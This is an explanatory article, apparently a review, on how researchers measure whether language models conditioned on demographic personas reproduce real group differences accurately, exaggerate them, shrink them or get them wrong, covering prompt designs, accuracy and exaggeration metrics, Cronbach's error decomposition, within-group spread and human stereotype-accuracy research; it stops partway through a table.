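# Telling stereotype from accurate group knowledge in persona-conditioned language models

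## How language models are made to speak as members of a group

Persona conditioning means giving a language model a description of a person or group and having it answer as that person or group. A language model is a program that continues text. It learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and its makers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. These instructions can include answering as somebody else, such as a retired rural Republican or a young Muslim woman. The answers may resemble what such people tend to say, exaggerate it, or have little to do with it.

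A typical prompt comes from *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), which used GPT-3.5 to imitate American voters. The prompt sets the date to November 3, 2020 and describes the speaker in the first person ("Racially, I am white"). She is a slightly conservative 53-year-old woman, an independent who leans Republican, does not attend church and takes some interest in politics. A question about the state of the economy follows, with five options from very good to very bad. The prompt ends with "My answer is", and the model fills in the answer. The researchers drew the traits at random for each invented respondent, so many runs together form a simulated opinion poll.

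### From a bare label to an interview

The simplest persona prompt contains only a group label. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) tests labels as short as "Chinese, Buddhist". A demographic profile adds further fields, such as age, sex, education and religion. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts these attributes in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question) and then asks a survey question, with no life story or instruction to act a part. More fields describe a more specific person, but the same study notes that fewer real respondents then fit the description. A survey of a thousand adults might include three hundred Republicans but only four who are also retired, rural and Catholic, which is too few to reveal much about what such a group thinks.

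A digital twin imitates one real person instead of a type. The researcher gives the model a respondent's earlier answers, usually along with the demographic profile, and then asks something new. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, use up to fifteen demographic fields and eight earlier answers, and withhold the person's true answer to the new question to compare it with the model's. Other twins draw on far more answers, as in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), whose dataset has 500 input questions for each of more than two thousand people and another 88 for the model to predict.

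Interview transcripts let people explain themselves in their own words. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions a project that used them to build twins of more than 1,000 people. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) uses detailed backstories of similar length, and a language model checks each one for consistency.

These forms differ in how much individuating information they contain, meaning facts about a particular person beyond group membership. If a prompt gives only "Chinese, Buddhist", the model's answer can only be a guess about Chinese Buddhists. A twin prompt contains both the group label and the person's own record. The model may rely on either, and a single answer is not enough to tell which.

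Prompts can also convey the same facts in different words. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected the prompts used in 47 papers and found that they differed in two ways. The first is how the model takes on the role, which can be directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through a mock interview in which the respondent has already stated her race and gender. The second is how the prompt signals the group, which can be by plain description, by form-like categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only by a name such as Ms. Hernandez. Combining the three options for each gives nine types of prompt. They hypothesized that an explicit label calls up stereotypes more readily than a name does, because the label appears closer to general talk about the group in the training text.

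Researchers then have to turn the output into data. Some simply have the model write its choice. Others use the fact that a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, which lets them read off a probability for each answer option. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) does this for one persona after another and averages the results:

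$$\hat{p}(r \mid q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(r \mid q, \pi_n)$$

Here $p(r \mid q, \pi_n)$ is the probability the model gives to response $r$ on question $q$ when it answers as persona $\pi_n$, and $N$ is the number of personas. To simulate Moldova, the researchers take Moldovan participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, turn each participant's answers into a persona, and average the response probabilities across these personas. The average is an estimate of what Moldovans think, although the researchers never ask the model for one directly.

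### Where personas are in use

Survey research is the most studied use. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built digital twins of its panel members and judged them a poor substitute for the real ones. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter announce that the polling company Gallup is also studying the method, in partnership with Simile, an AI company founded by Stanford researchers. Wang and colleagues note that market-research firms already sell synthetic panels, and that researchers use twins to fill in answers to questions a respondent skipped or to predict answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

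Role-play is a looser use of personas. A novelist may want dialogue for a Texan rancher, or a teacher may want to practice a conversation with a worried parent. Lutz and colleagues study a limited form of role-play, in which the model writes a self-description or a social media biography for its persona. An invented rancher can't be checked against a poll, and the writer may want an unusual one anyway. But if a thousand invented ranchers all talk alike, together they portray ranchers as a group.

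Assistants that adapt to a user's stated identity are persona-conditioned only in a loose sense, since the model speaks to a member of the group and not as one. But the mechanism is much the same, because a description of a person in the prompt shifts the answers. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) examines this effect with 1,000 anonymised profiles from the World Values Survey and 55 questions on values, five from each of eleven topics. Its hypothesis is that a demographic profile moves the model's answers towards the average of the user's group, so that they reflect less of what sets that user apart. A user who notices this can correct the assistant, while an absent survey respondent cannot.

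### What a stereotype is

In everyday speech, calling a belief a stereotype is a criticism, and usually implies that the belief is false. Many psychologists now use the word more neutrally, for any belief about what the members of a group are like, whether true or false. In this sense, "most nurses are women" and "redheads are short-tempered" are both stereotypes.

Older definitions made falsity part of what a stereotype is. In 1935, the psychologists Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly described a stereotype as a fixed impression that "conforms very little to the facts", a definition the philosopher Erin Beeghly quotes in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*. Beeghly distinguishes the claim that stereotypes are always false from the weaker claim that they typically are. The philosopher Lawrence Blum holds something like the weaker claim, because he thinks falseness is a large part of what people object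 to in stereotypes.

One problem with defining stereotypes as inaccurate is logical. If every belief about a group is a stereotype and every stereotype is false, then it is false that men and women differ in average height, and also false that they do not. Reserving the word for false beliefs avoids this contradiction, but then nobody can call a belief a stereotype before checking it against data, and few studies of stereotypes do this. *On the Pervasiveness and Logical Incoherence of Defining Stereotypes as Inaccurate*, a chapter by the psychologist Lee Jussim, argues that such definitions either contradict themselves or make nearly all existing research on stereotypes irrelevant.

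Defining stereotypes as inaccurate would cause a practical problem for work on language models, because it would rule out accurate stereotypes in advance. If a model gives its rural persona more conservative views than its urban one, a critic who calls this a stereotype is, under the old definition, also calling it inaccurate. A defender can then refute the charge by showing that the output matches the polls. Neither learns anything about the model beyond what the comparison with polls shows.

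Beeghly recounts a legal dispute in which the definition of "stereotype" mattered. American immigration law made it harder for an unmarried father than for an unmarried mother to pass citizenship to a child born abroad. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Nguyen v. INS* (2001). Justice Kennedy reasoned that mothers plainly have a better chance to form a bond with the child, and concluded, "This is not a stereotype." Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that a stereotype "may enjoy empirical support" and still be an impermissible basis for a law. Beeghly favors dropping falsity from the definition, because even true and well-supported stereotypes can help to keep a group down. Accuracy still matters under her argument, but finding a belief accurate does not settle whether anyone should act on it.

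It is also unclear what makes a stereotype true. People usually state stereotypes without quantities, as in "women are empathetic", a kind of sentence linguists call a generic. Beeghly describes an account by the linguist Ariel Cohen in which some generics are true if at least half the group has the trait, and others are true if the group has it more often than outsiders do. A trait found in 30 percent of a group and 20 percent of everyone else meets the second condition but not the first. Simulated survey answers are easier to check because researchers can compare their percentages and averages with real ones.

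### Four results of a check against real data

Psychologists call the data about the real group the criterion. Suppose a good poll finds that 60 percent of retired people and 50 percent of students agree with a statement. The group gap is the difference between the two shares, here 10 points. A researcher asks a model to respond many times as a retired person and many times as a student, then calculates the group gap in its answers.

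| Retired personas who agree | Student personas who agree | Model's group gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10 points | Accurate |
| 70% | 40% | 30 points | Caricature |
| 56% | 54% | 2 points | Shrinkage |
| 50% | 60% | −10 points | Unrelated to the group (reversed) |

A caricature gets the direction of a group difference right but exaggerates its size. A model can also caricature a group while getting its averages right, if answers within the group vary too little. Real retired people disagree with one another on almost everything, so if every retired persona picks the same middling option, the group is still caricatured even if the average is correct. Some papers reserve the word "stereotyping" for this kind of exaggeration. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), for example, contrasts stereotyping with "flattening", its word for shrinkage, the loss of differences between groups.

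A model's answers for a group can be unrelated to the group's actual views without being the opposite of them. For example, a model might answer differently as a retired person and as a student on a question about taxes, where the two groups happen to agree, but give the same answer as both on a question about pensions, where they disagree. The average gap between its answers for the two groups could look reasonable even though the gaps are on the wrong questions.

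A model whose personas all sound alike, or differ in the wrong direction, has shown neither real knowledge of the groups nor an exaggerated stereotype of them. Shrinkage and unrelated output matter because people who argue about this publicly often consider only those two possibilities.

Results don't always fit the table's categories neatly. A model that gave 80 and 70 percent would have the gap exactly right but both shares wrong by 20 points. The classification also depends on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues count a real difference as reproduced, missed or reversed. Leaving sampling error aside, their rule would count a model gap of 2 points as missed and one of −10 as reversed, but it would count gaps of 10 and 30 both as reproduced, since both are clear differences in the right direction. They therefore also report the ratio of the model's gap to the real one, because the three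 categories alone don't separate accuracy from caricature.

### Answering as a member and answering about members

A first-order answer is one given as a member of a group, and a second-order answer is a prediction of how members of the group would answer. For example, "You are a Republican. Should the state protect this forest?" calls for a first-order answer, while "What share of Republicans would protect this forest?" calls for a second-order one. In one study from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans gave their own views on six environmental items and then estimated how a typical member of the other party would respond. The researchers also put the six items to chatbots conditioned on each party. This gives three sets of answers for each party, such as Republicans' own views, Democrats' estimates of those views, and the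 answers of a chatbot speaking as a Republican.

Human stereotypes are beliefs about others, so psychologists test their accuracy by comparing second-order answers with the criterion. Most persona studies collect first-order answers from the model and assume, perhaps fairly, that their average is the model's estimate of the group. But a model could report the correct share of Republicans who oppose the forest when asked directly, and still play nearly every individual Republican as a firm opponent.

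The prompts often don't make clear whether they ask for a first-order or a second-order answer. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt tells the model to "predict how this person would answer", but the user's message begins "You are a survey respondent" and asks for "your answer", so the result could be counted as either kind.

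The two kinds can also be nested. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, simulated partisans guess what the other party believes. Real partisans often guess wrong, so a faithful persona has to be wrong in the same way. A simulated Democrat is therefore judged against what real Democrats say about Republicans, however far that is from what Republicans think.

Anyone who uses such a model needs to tell accurate output from caricature, shrinkage and noise, which takes real data and a choice of measure. They also need to decide which of these the model should express, and the answer may well change with the task. Lutz and colleagues expect a model's survey answers to differ between groups, because real opinions differ. But they don't want its self-descriptions to differ on the basis of race or gender alone, because they see little evidence that real people's self-descriptions differ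 that way.

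## How the accuracy of a stereotype is measured

To measure a stereotype's accuracy, psychologists find out what somebody believes about a group, find data on what the group is really like, and compare the two. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, complain that researchers often skip a step. Some cite a real difference between groups, or the lack of one, as evidence about people's stereotypes without asking anyone what they believe. According to the paper, the first study to complete all three steps came out in 1978, more than fifty years after the concept of a stereotype entered social science.

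### Beliefs, criteria and believers

A stereotype's accuracy can be measured only if data could contradict the belief, as with "most Dutch people support legal marijuana." Jussim and colleagues therefore exclude feelings, such as "I don't like the Dutch," and rules, such as "girls should wear pink." Persona studies can still use some of these statements, because a poll can measure how many people in a group agree with them. For example, a model's estimate of the share of retired men who think girls should wear pink can be checked against a poll.

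The criterion can come from official records such as a census, from a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), or from what members of the group report about themselves in a representative survey. Persona studies mostly use surveys because there are no official records of opinions. Researchers disagree about which surveys are good enough.

Surveys also have sampling error. With 300 respondents in each of two groups and opinion near an even split, the measured gap between the groups has a standard error of about 4 points, so a real gap of 10 points could easily be measured as 5 or 15. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) estimates the effect of this error by splitting its human respondents into two random halves, correlating the halves' results across questions, and repeating this 1,000 times. If the two halves correlated at only .80, a model that correlated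 with the human results at .75 would have little room to improve.

Psychologists separate personal stereotypes, the beliefs of one individual, from consensual stereotypes, which they usually measure as the average belief of a sample. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, so a consensual stereotype can be accurate even if few people in the sample are. For a language model, the closest equivalent of a personal stereotype is a single run, and that of a consensual stereotype is an average over many runs or several models. Runs of one model share the same training, so averaging them removes the randomness in the answers but not the systematic errors. Averaging over different models may also cancel some systematic errors, if the models err in different directions.

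A single answer to a second-order question, such as what share of Republicans would protect a forest, is a complete belief about the group. An answer to a first-order question is only one invented Republican's vote, so estimating a percentage takes many runs. Even with 100 yes-or-no answers per persona, the estimated gap between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### Discrepancy, correlation and exaggeration

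Take two groups and a set of survey items. Write $h_i$ for the real group gap on item $i$, $m_i$ for the gap in the model's answers, and $n$ for the number of items. The discrepancy score is the average distance between the two:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|m_i-h_i\right|$$

Perfect accuracy gives 0. The formula drops the sign of each error so that an error of +10 on one item does not cancel an error of −10 on another.

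The same formula works for levels, meaning the groups' actual shares or averages, but the result can be quite different. Wang and colleagues report both kinds of error. For gaps, they average the distance $|m_i-h_i|$ over pairs of groups. For levels, they add up the absolute differences between the model's share and the real share for every answer option, then halve the total.

Jussim's research group has proposed cut-offs, chosen by convention, for judging discrepancies between an estimate and the criterion. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 10 percentage points or 0.25 standard deviations of the criterion, and inaccurate if it is more than 20 points or 0.50 standard deviations away. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) The group describes estimates in between as a mixture of accuracy and inaccuracy.

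Correlational accuracy measures how well the model's gaps rise and fall with the real ones, whatever their size:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2\,\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are the average gaps over all items. An $r$ of 1 means the two sets of gaps move together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means they move in exactly opposite directions. The same research group counts an $r$ of .40 or more as accurate, .25 to .40 as moderately accurate, and anything lower as inaccurate. It justifies the .40 threshold on the grounds that psychologists conventionally call such a correlation large. Under a standard conversion, a person whose beliefs have that correlation would be right about 70 percent of the time when sorting items into a higher and a lower half.

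The exaggeration ratio is the model's gap divided by the real one, $m_i/h_i$. A ratio of 1 means the model's gap is the correct size, above 1 means it is exaggerated, and between 0 and 1 means it is too small. A negative ratio means the gap is in the wrong direction. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) provides gaps for calculating this ratio. It had language models play mental health patients of different races and compared the severity of their symptoms with population data. In the population data, White people score 0.755 points higher than Asian people.

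| Model | Simulated gap | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.403 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.708 | 0.94 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.447 | 1.92 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.736 | 2.30 |

So one real difference came out at anything from half its size to more than double, depending on the model.

When the real gap between two groups is small, a small error can produce a large ratio. A model that turns a gap of 1 point into 6 has a ratio of 6, although it is only 5 points off. Wang and colleagues therefore take the median ratio, and only over pairs of groups whose real gap is at least 5 points and clearly different from zero. This excludes groups that agree, so the score can't detect whether a model invents differences between them. The filter probably also biases the result slightly towards shrinkage, since gaps that pass a minimum size in a survey are on average somewhat smaller in reality than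 the survey shows.

Some studies check only the direction of each difference between groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had models stand in for members of a South Korean citizens' panel and compared 21 pairs of groups whose real members differed by more than 5 points. GPT-6-sol ordered all 21 pairs correctly, but its simulated group members were 10 points from the real members on average. Claude-Haiku was also off by 10 points on average but ordered only 18 pairs correctly. A study that reports only direction or only distance therefore leaves the other unknown.

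### Three invented models

An invented example shows how these measures work together. Suppose a poll finds the following gaps, in percentage points, between two groups on five items, and three models try to reproduce them. The last column is a simple guess that the groups never differ.

| | Real gap | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | "No difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10 | 25 | 2 | −5 | 0 |
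| Item B | −5 | −12.5 | −1 | 15 | 0 |
| Item C | 15 | 37.5 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Item D | −5 | −12.5 | −1 | 10 | 0 |
| Item E | 10 | 25 | 2 | −5 | 0 |
| Correlation $r$ | | 1 | 1 | −.57 | undefined |
| Median exaggeration ratio | | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 13.5 | 7.2 | 14 | 9 |

Model 1 is a caricature, since it gets every direction right but multiplies every gap by 2.5. Model 3 gets the direction wrong on four items out of five. Yet their average errors are almost the same, at 13.5 and 14. Squaring the errors before averaging, as many studies do, doesn't separate the models either (the square roots of the averages are 14.6 and 14.8). The error alone therefore doesn't show that Model 1 has the whole pattern of differences right and Model 3 has almost none of it.

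Correlation easily separates those two but doesn't measure the size of the gaps. Models 1 and 2 both have an $r$ of 1, even though Model 1's gaps are more than twelve times as large as Model 2's.

Model 2 also has the smallest error of the three, averaging 7.2 points. It passes the 10-point rule even though it erases four fifths of every gap. The "no difference" guess also passes, with an average error of 9 points. The rule suits questions like what share of a group finishes college, where a guess can be wrong by 50 points. But group gaps in opinion are often small, so a 10-point allowance can be larger than the gap being tested. The error of the "no difference" guess is a fairer benchmark for gaps. Model 2 does slightly better than that guess, and Models 1 and 3 do worse.

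The ratio can mislead if researchers compute it from the average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs, instead of item by item. Model 3's gaps average 9 points in size, the same as the real ones, so it would get a perfect ratio of 1 even though its gaps go in the wrong directions.

The correlation also depends on which way each item is worded. Survey designers often reverse an item, so that "the state should protect this forest" becomes "the state should let loggers have this forest". This flips the sign of the gap in both the real data and the model's answers, though the groups themselves haven't changed. If the designers reverse items B and D, the real gaps become 10, 5, 15, 5 and 10, and Model 3's become −5, −15, 10, −10 and −5. Model 3's correlation rises from −.57 to .96, even though it still has the direction wrong on four of the five items and its error is still 14.

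The reason is that $r$ compares each gap with the average gap, and reversing an item moves the average. An uncentred measure leaves the averages out:

$$u=\frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2\,\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

Reversing an item flips the sign of both $m_i$ and $h_i$, so their product stays the same. Models 1 and 2 still get 1, and Model 3 gets −.16 however the designers word the items. A constant error can also lower the uncentred measure, $u$, but it doesn't change $r$. A model that added 10 points to every real gap would have an $r$ of 1 even though it had items B and D backwards, but its $u$ would be .87.

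### What a single accuracy score mixes together

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that one accuracy score can have several causes. Early in that decade, they studied "empathy" by having one person predict how another would fill in a questionnaire, and counted a small total error as a sign of insight. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach (1954) showed with algebra that this total is the sum of several components, and argued that they don't all reflect the same ability. Psychologists usually cite his 1955 journal article, which makes the same argument.

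His analysis carries over to models if groups take the place of the people whose answers the judge predicts. Let $e_{gi}$ be the model's error on the average answer of group $g$ to item $i$, with $G$ groups and $n$ items. Let $\bar e_g$ be its average error for a group, $\bar e_i$ its average error on an item, and $\bar e$ its average error overall. The mean squared error then splits exactly into four parts:

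$$\frac{1}{Gn}\sum_{g,i}e_{gi}^2=\bar e^{\,2}+\frac{1}{G}\sum_g(\bar e_g-\bar e)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\bar e_i-\bar e)^2+\frac{1}{Gn}\sum_{g,i}(e_{gi}-\bar e_g-\bar e_i+\bar e)^2$$

| Part, in order | Cronbach's name | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar e^{\,2}$ | Elevation | Answers are too high or too low across the board |
| Average over groups | Differential elevation | One group scores too high relative to another on all items together |
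| Average over items | Stereotype accuracy | Some items are too popular relative to others, in all groups together |
| Remainder | Differential accuracy | The wrong groups favour the wrong items |

Cronbach's term "stereotype accuracy" is confusing here because it means knowledge of how people in general tend to answer, not of how groups differ. A model can do very well on this measure without knowing anything about groups, because some statements are popular with nearly everyone. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* reports a rank correlation of .71 between simulated and real average answers across 22 questions. That is useful for drafting a questionnaire, but a model that gave every persona the same answers could achieve it too. In a separate test of group differences, the simulated respondents correctly predicted the direction of the difference for three of four ways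 of dividing people, but failed for political ideology.

Cronbach took an example of a misleading total from an earlier study, which had asked members of several groups to estimate what percentage of their group would agree with various statements. Leaders made smaller errors than other members, but Cronbach pointed out that they may simply have used the right part of the percentage scale more often. This difference in elevation would not show that leaders understand their followers' particular opinions better.

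Subtracting one group's share from the other's removes elevation and errors about an item's general popularity, because both shift the two shares equally. In the earlier case of a model with the right gap but both shares 20 points too high, the whole error is elevation, so it disappears. Only differential elevation and differential accuracy remain, the two parts that concern differences between groups.

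Cronbach also worked out how boldly a judge should distinguish between people. Suppose that the real values have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, that the judge's predictions have a standard deviation of $s$, and that the two correlate at $r$. Leaving elevation aside, the mean squared error is

$$s^2+\sigma^2-2rs\sigma$$

and it is smallest when $s=r\sigma$. A judge with perfect knowledge should make distinctions as large as the real ones, and everybody else should make smaller ones. Once $s$ exceeds $2r\sigma$, the judge does worse than somebody who makes no distinctions at all.

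One of the judges in Cronbach's data had this problem. Eight candidates for jobs as interviewers had interviewed one another at Cornell University and then predicted one another's answers to questions about how it went. Judge 8 knew which items would get higher answers, with a correlation of .92, but exaggerated the differences between them. The predictions for the items had a standard deviation of .76, when the real one was .44. The formula gives this judge an error of about .16, compared with .19 for a judge who predicted the same average for every item and .03 for one with the same knowledge and the ideal spread, so exaggeration removed most of the benefit of the judge's knowledge. Cronbach warned that eight people were too few to generalise from, and the case is better as an illustration of the algebra than as evidence about judges.

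A belief that counts as accurate under the cut-offs above can have a larger squared error than the belief that groups do not differ. A correlation of .40 with reality meets the cut-off, but if the believed differences are as large as the real ones, the formula gives a squared error of $1.2\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for someone who sees no differences. A low error is also ambiguous evidence of a model's accuracy. If a model is trained to keep squared errors small and its predictions about a group are uncertain, it does best by shrinking the group gaps, and a researcher who ranks models by error alone will rank it higher for doing so.

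### Exaggeration, dislike and the full-accuracy design

Cronbach's parts don't distinguish between flattering and unflattering errors. Somebody who overestimates how many members of a group are unemployed might be exaggerating a real difference, or might think badly of the group in general, or might overestimate every small percentage. Judd and Park (1993), in *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*, set out a way to separate these. They distinguish three kinds of inaccuracy:

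- Stereotypic inaccuracy is overestimating (or underestimating) the traits that are typical of a group relative to the traits that are not.
- Valence inaccuracy is overestimating bad traits relative to good ones, or the reverse.
- Dispersion inaccuracy is believing that the members of a group are more alike, or more varied, than they are.

Measuring all three requires a "full-accuracy design", in which members of two groups each judge both groups and the researcher has a criterion for both. The traits judged include good and bad traits typical of each group.

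In *Framing Interethnic Ideology*, Wolsko, Park and colleagues (2000) used this method to score real estimates. White students at the University of Colorado read an essay in favour of either colour-blindness or multiculturalism, then estimated what percentage of Black and of White Americans had various attributes. An attribute counted as stereotypic of whichever group actually had it more often, even if it was rare in both. Unemployment was therefore stereotypic of Black Americans, whose unemployment rate was 10.6 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for White Americans.

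The students who had read the colour-blind essay overestimated how many Black Americans had the negative attributes stereotypic of that group, but they understated the difference between Black and White Americans. On average, they estimated that 33.5 percent of Black Americans and 27.2 percent of White Americans had these attributes, when the actual figures were 18.3 and 9.5 percent. Because they overestimated the share of White Americans by more, they put the difference at 6.3 points instead of 8.8. The estimates for Black Americans alone would have made the stereotype look exaggerated.

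The pattern held over all the attributes. Stereotypic attributes were actually 22 points more common than counterstereotypic ones. The colour-blind readers estimated the difference at about 15 points and the multicultural readers at about 18, which are exaggeration ratios of roughly 0.7 and 0.8. The estimates also showed valence inaccuracy. The colour-blind readers overestimated negative attributes more than positive ones for both groups, by 14.8 points for Black Americans and 7.0 for White Americans. So the same students understated the differences between the groups and took too negative a view of both, especially of Black Americans, and a single error score would have hidden this.

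This study had only White judges, so it cannot distinguish a shared belief from favouritism towards one's own group. Black students would have shown the same valence inaccuracy in the first case and the opposite in the second. Judd, Park and colleagues (1995), in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, had 46 Black and 48 White first-year students judge both groups on 17 attributes. The researchers chose these attributes from interviews with eight students about what was typical of each group on campus, whereas Wolsko and colleagues used real prevalence to decide what was stereotypic. This choice probably affects the result, because traits that come to mind first are the most likely to be exaggerated, while a trait with a huge real gap leaves little room for exaggeration.

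Persona studies can use most of this method. A language model can simulate Republicans and Democrats, and both personas can answer questions about both parties. More often, a researcher only wants to know how a model portrays two groups. The study then needs some items that one group agrees with more, some that the other agrees with more, and some on which they don't differ, with flattering and unflattering statements in each set. Without that balance, a model that tends to agree with every statement, or to describe everyone favorably, can appear to exaggerate or understate group differences.

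### The spread within a group

Everything so far concerns averages. In 1990 Park and Judd separated two ways in which people may see a group as uniform, and Judd and colleagues describe how to measure each. Perceived stereotypicality is how strongly the group as a whole seems to fit its stereotype. Researchers ask what percentage of members have the stereotypic traits and what percentage have counterstereotypic ones, and subtract the second from the first. Perceived dispersion is how far members seem to differ from one another. People mark where the group's average, highest and lowest members stand on a scale, and the score is the distance between the highest and lowest. Alternatively, people estimate how members are distributed across the whole scale, and researchers calculate a standard deviation. Two people may agree that retired voters are fairly conservative on average, while one thinks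 their opinions vary widely and the other thinks they are nearly identical.

To check such beliefs, the researchers need the real spread. *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* takes it from the self-ratings of random samples of group members. It scores the beliefs by discrepancy (how far the perceived spread is from the real one) and by correlation (whether a judge sees more variety on the traits that really vary more). With a model, researchers can simply calculate the spread of its answers for one group. Dispersion accuracy is then a ratio:

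$$\frac{s_{\text{model}}}{s_{\text{real}}}$$

Here both terms are within-group standard deviations, and 1 means the right amount of variety.

Persona studies often use a different number, the variance explained. This is the share of all variation in answers that is accounted for by group membership. For two groups of equal size with a gap of $d$ between their averages and a standard deviation of $s$ within each, it is

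$$\eta^2=\frac{(d/2)^2}{(d/2)^2+s^2}$$

Suppose that two groups' average answers differ by 0.3 on a five-point scale and that answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.1. Each average is 0.15 from the midpoint between them, so group membership explains $0.0225/(0.0225+1.21)$, or 1.8 percent, of the variation. Now suppose that a model reproduces both averages exactly but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.4 within each group. Group membership then explains $0.0225/(0.0225+0.16)$, or 12.3 percent, of the variation. The model would get a perfect score on any measure based only on group averages, even though group membership explains almost seven times as much of the variation in its personas' answers as in real people's.

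A model could also reach 12.3 percent with the full standard deviation of 1.1, by inflating the gap from 0.3 to 0.825. Variance explained is the same in both cases, so it can show that a model caricatures groups, but not whether it does so by widening the gap or narrowing the spread. Because it is based on squares, it also makes exaggeration look larger than a ratio of gaps would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, and up to about 67 percent of the variation in one model's answers. The paper calls this roughly a forty-fold exaggeration. Converted into standard deviations, differences between political groups are about 12 times as large in that model as among real people, relative to the differences within groups. This figure is still very large, and it is the one to compare with an exaggeration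 ratio, but it doesn't show how much of the exaggeration comes from wide gaps and how much from narrow spread.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses two scales to separate large differences between personas from low overall variation in a model's answers. The persona, meaning everything in the demographic description together, explains 0.192 of the variance in real people's answers. It explains 0.695 of the variance in Gemini's own answers and 0.731 in GPT-5-mini's. Dividing the variance that the persona produces in each model by the variance of real answers instead gives 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini has the higher figure on the first scale and the lower one on the second because its answers vary less overall, so any given difference between personas is a larger share of its total variance. Both models still far exceed the human figure on the common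 scale, so low variation can't fully explain the result.

Low spread can also result from how a study collects answers. Many studies collect one best guess per persona, and even perfect guesses would vary less than real answers, because people with the same description answer differently. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) calculates how much less. It groups 462,000 World Values Survey records whose persona descriptions would be identical (apart from exact age), and measures how much of the variation in answers lies between groups. An ideal guesser's answers would have on average 0.31 times the real standard deviation, and between 0.08 and 0.47 times on individual questions. This follows Cronbach's rule that the best spread for a prediction is $r\sigma$. A dispersion ratio of 0.3 from single best guesses is therefore not evidence of caricature.

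The remedy is to sample many answers from each persona, or read the model's probability for every option, and calculate the spread from those, though even this may not be enough. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the variation between repeated runs of the same persona was 12 percent of the variation that remains among real people after accounting for the persona.

A high variance explained also does not show whether a digital twin drew on the group label or on the person's own record. Wang and colleagues devised a regrouping test for label-following, which means answering more from the label than from what the prompt reveals about the individual. They give the model a real respondent's earlier answers with someone else's demographic profile, drawn at random. Then they sort the model's replies twice, once by the respondents' true groups and once by the labels in the prompt. If sorting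 by label reveals more group differences, the differences came mainly from the label and not from the person.

### Reading the scores together

Direction comes first, because a ratio has no clear meaning for a model that has the directions wrong. The size of the gaps and the spread within groups come next. It helps to report the model's error next to that of a "no difference" guess on the same items. In a small sample, a noisy estimate near zero doesn't show that a gap is missing, because it is compatible with a fair-sized difference. Wang and colleagues say that a model shows no difference only if the 90 percent interval around its gap lies entirely within 5 points of zero. The table below assumes enough data to make that judgment. It also leaves out elevation, so a model in any row may still have every group's answers too high or too low.

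| Agreement in direction ($u$) | Exaggeration ratio | Error, next to guessing "no difference" | Spread within groups | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near 1 | Much lower | Near the real spread | Accurate |
| High | Well above 1 | Lower at first, higher once the ratio passes 2 | Any | Caricature: gaps too large |
| High | Near 1 | Much lower | Too small, with variance explained too high | Caricature: members too alike |
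| High | Well below 1 | Somewhat lower | Any | Shrinkage |
| Undefined | 0 | The same | Any | Shrinkage: gaps gone |
| Near zero or negative | Not meaningful | Usually higher | Any | Unrelated to the group |

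## How accurate human stereotypes are, and why psychologists disagree

A language model learns about groups mostly from what people have written, so it is likely to pick up both their accurate and their mistaken beliefs about one another. Psychologists have compared people's beliefs about groups with real data in more than fifty studies. They disagree, sometimes heatedly, mostly about what those comparisons mean.

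### What people get right and wrong

Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015) make the best-known case for accuracy in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*. They collected correlations between people's beliefs about groups and the groups' actual characteristics, and counted how many exceed .50. By an earlier tally, only about 5 percent of all effects in social psychology are that large. The table gives their counts for studies that compared beliefs with data on the same population, such as census figures for a belief about African Americans in general.

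| Belief about | Consensual correlations above .50 | Personal correlations above .50 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
| National character | 43% | No data |
| Other groups, such as occupations | 96% | 63% |

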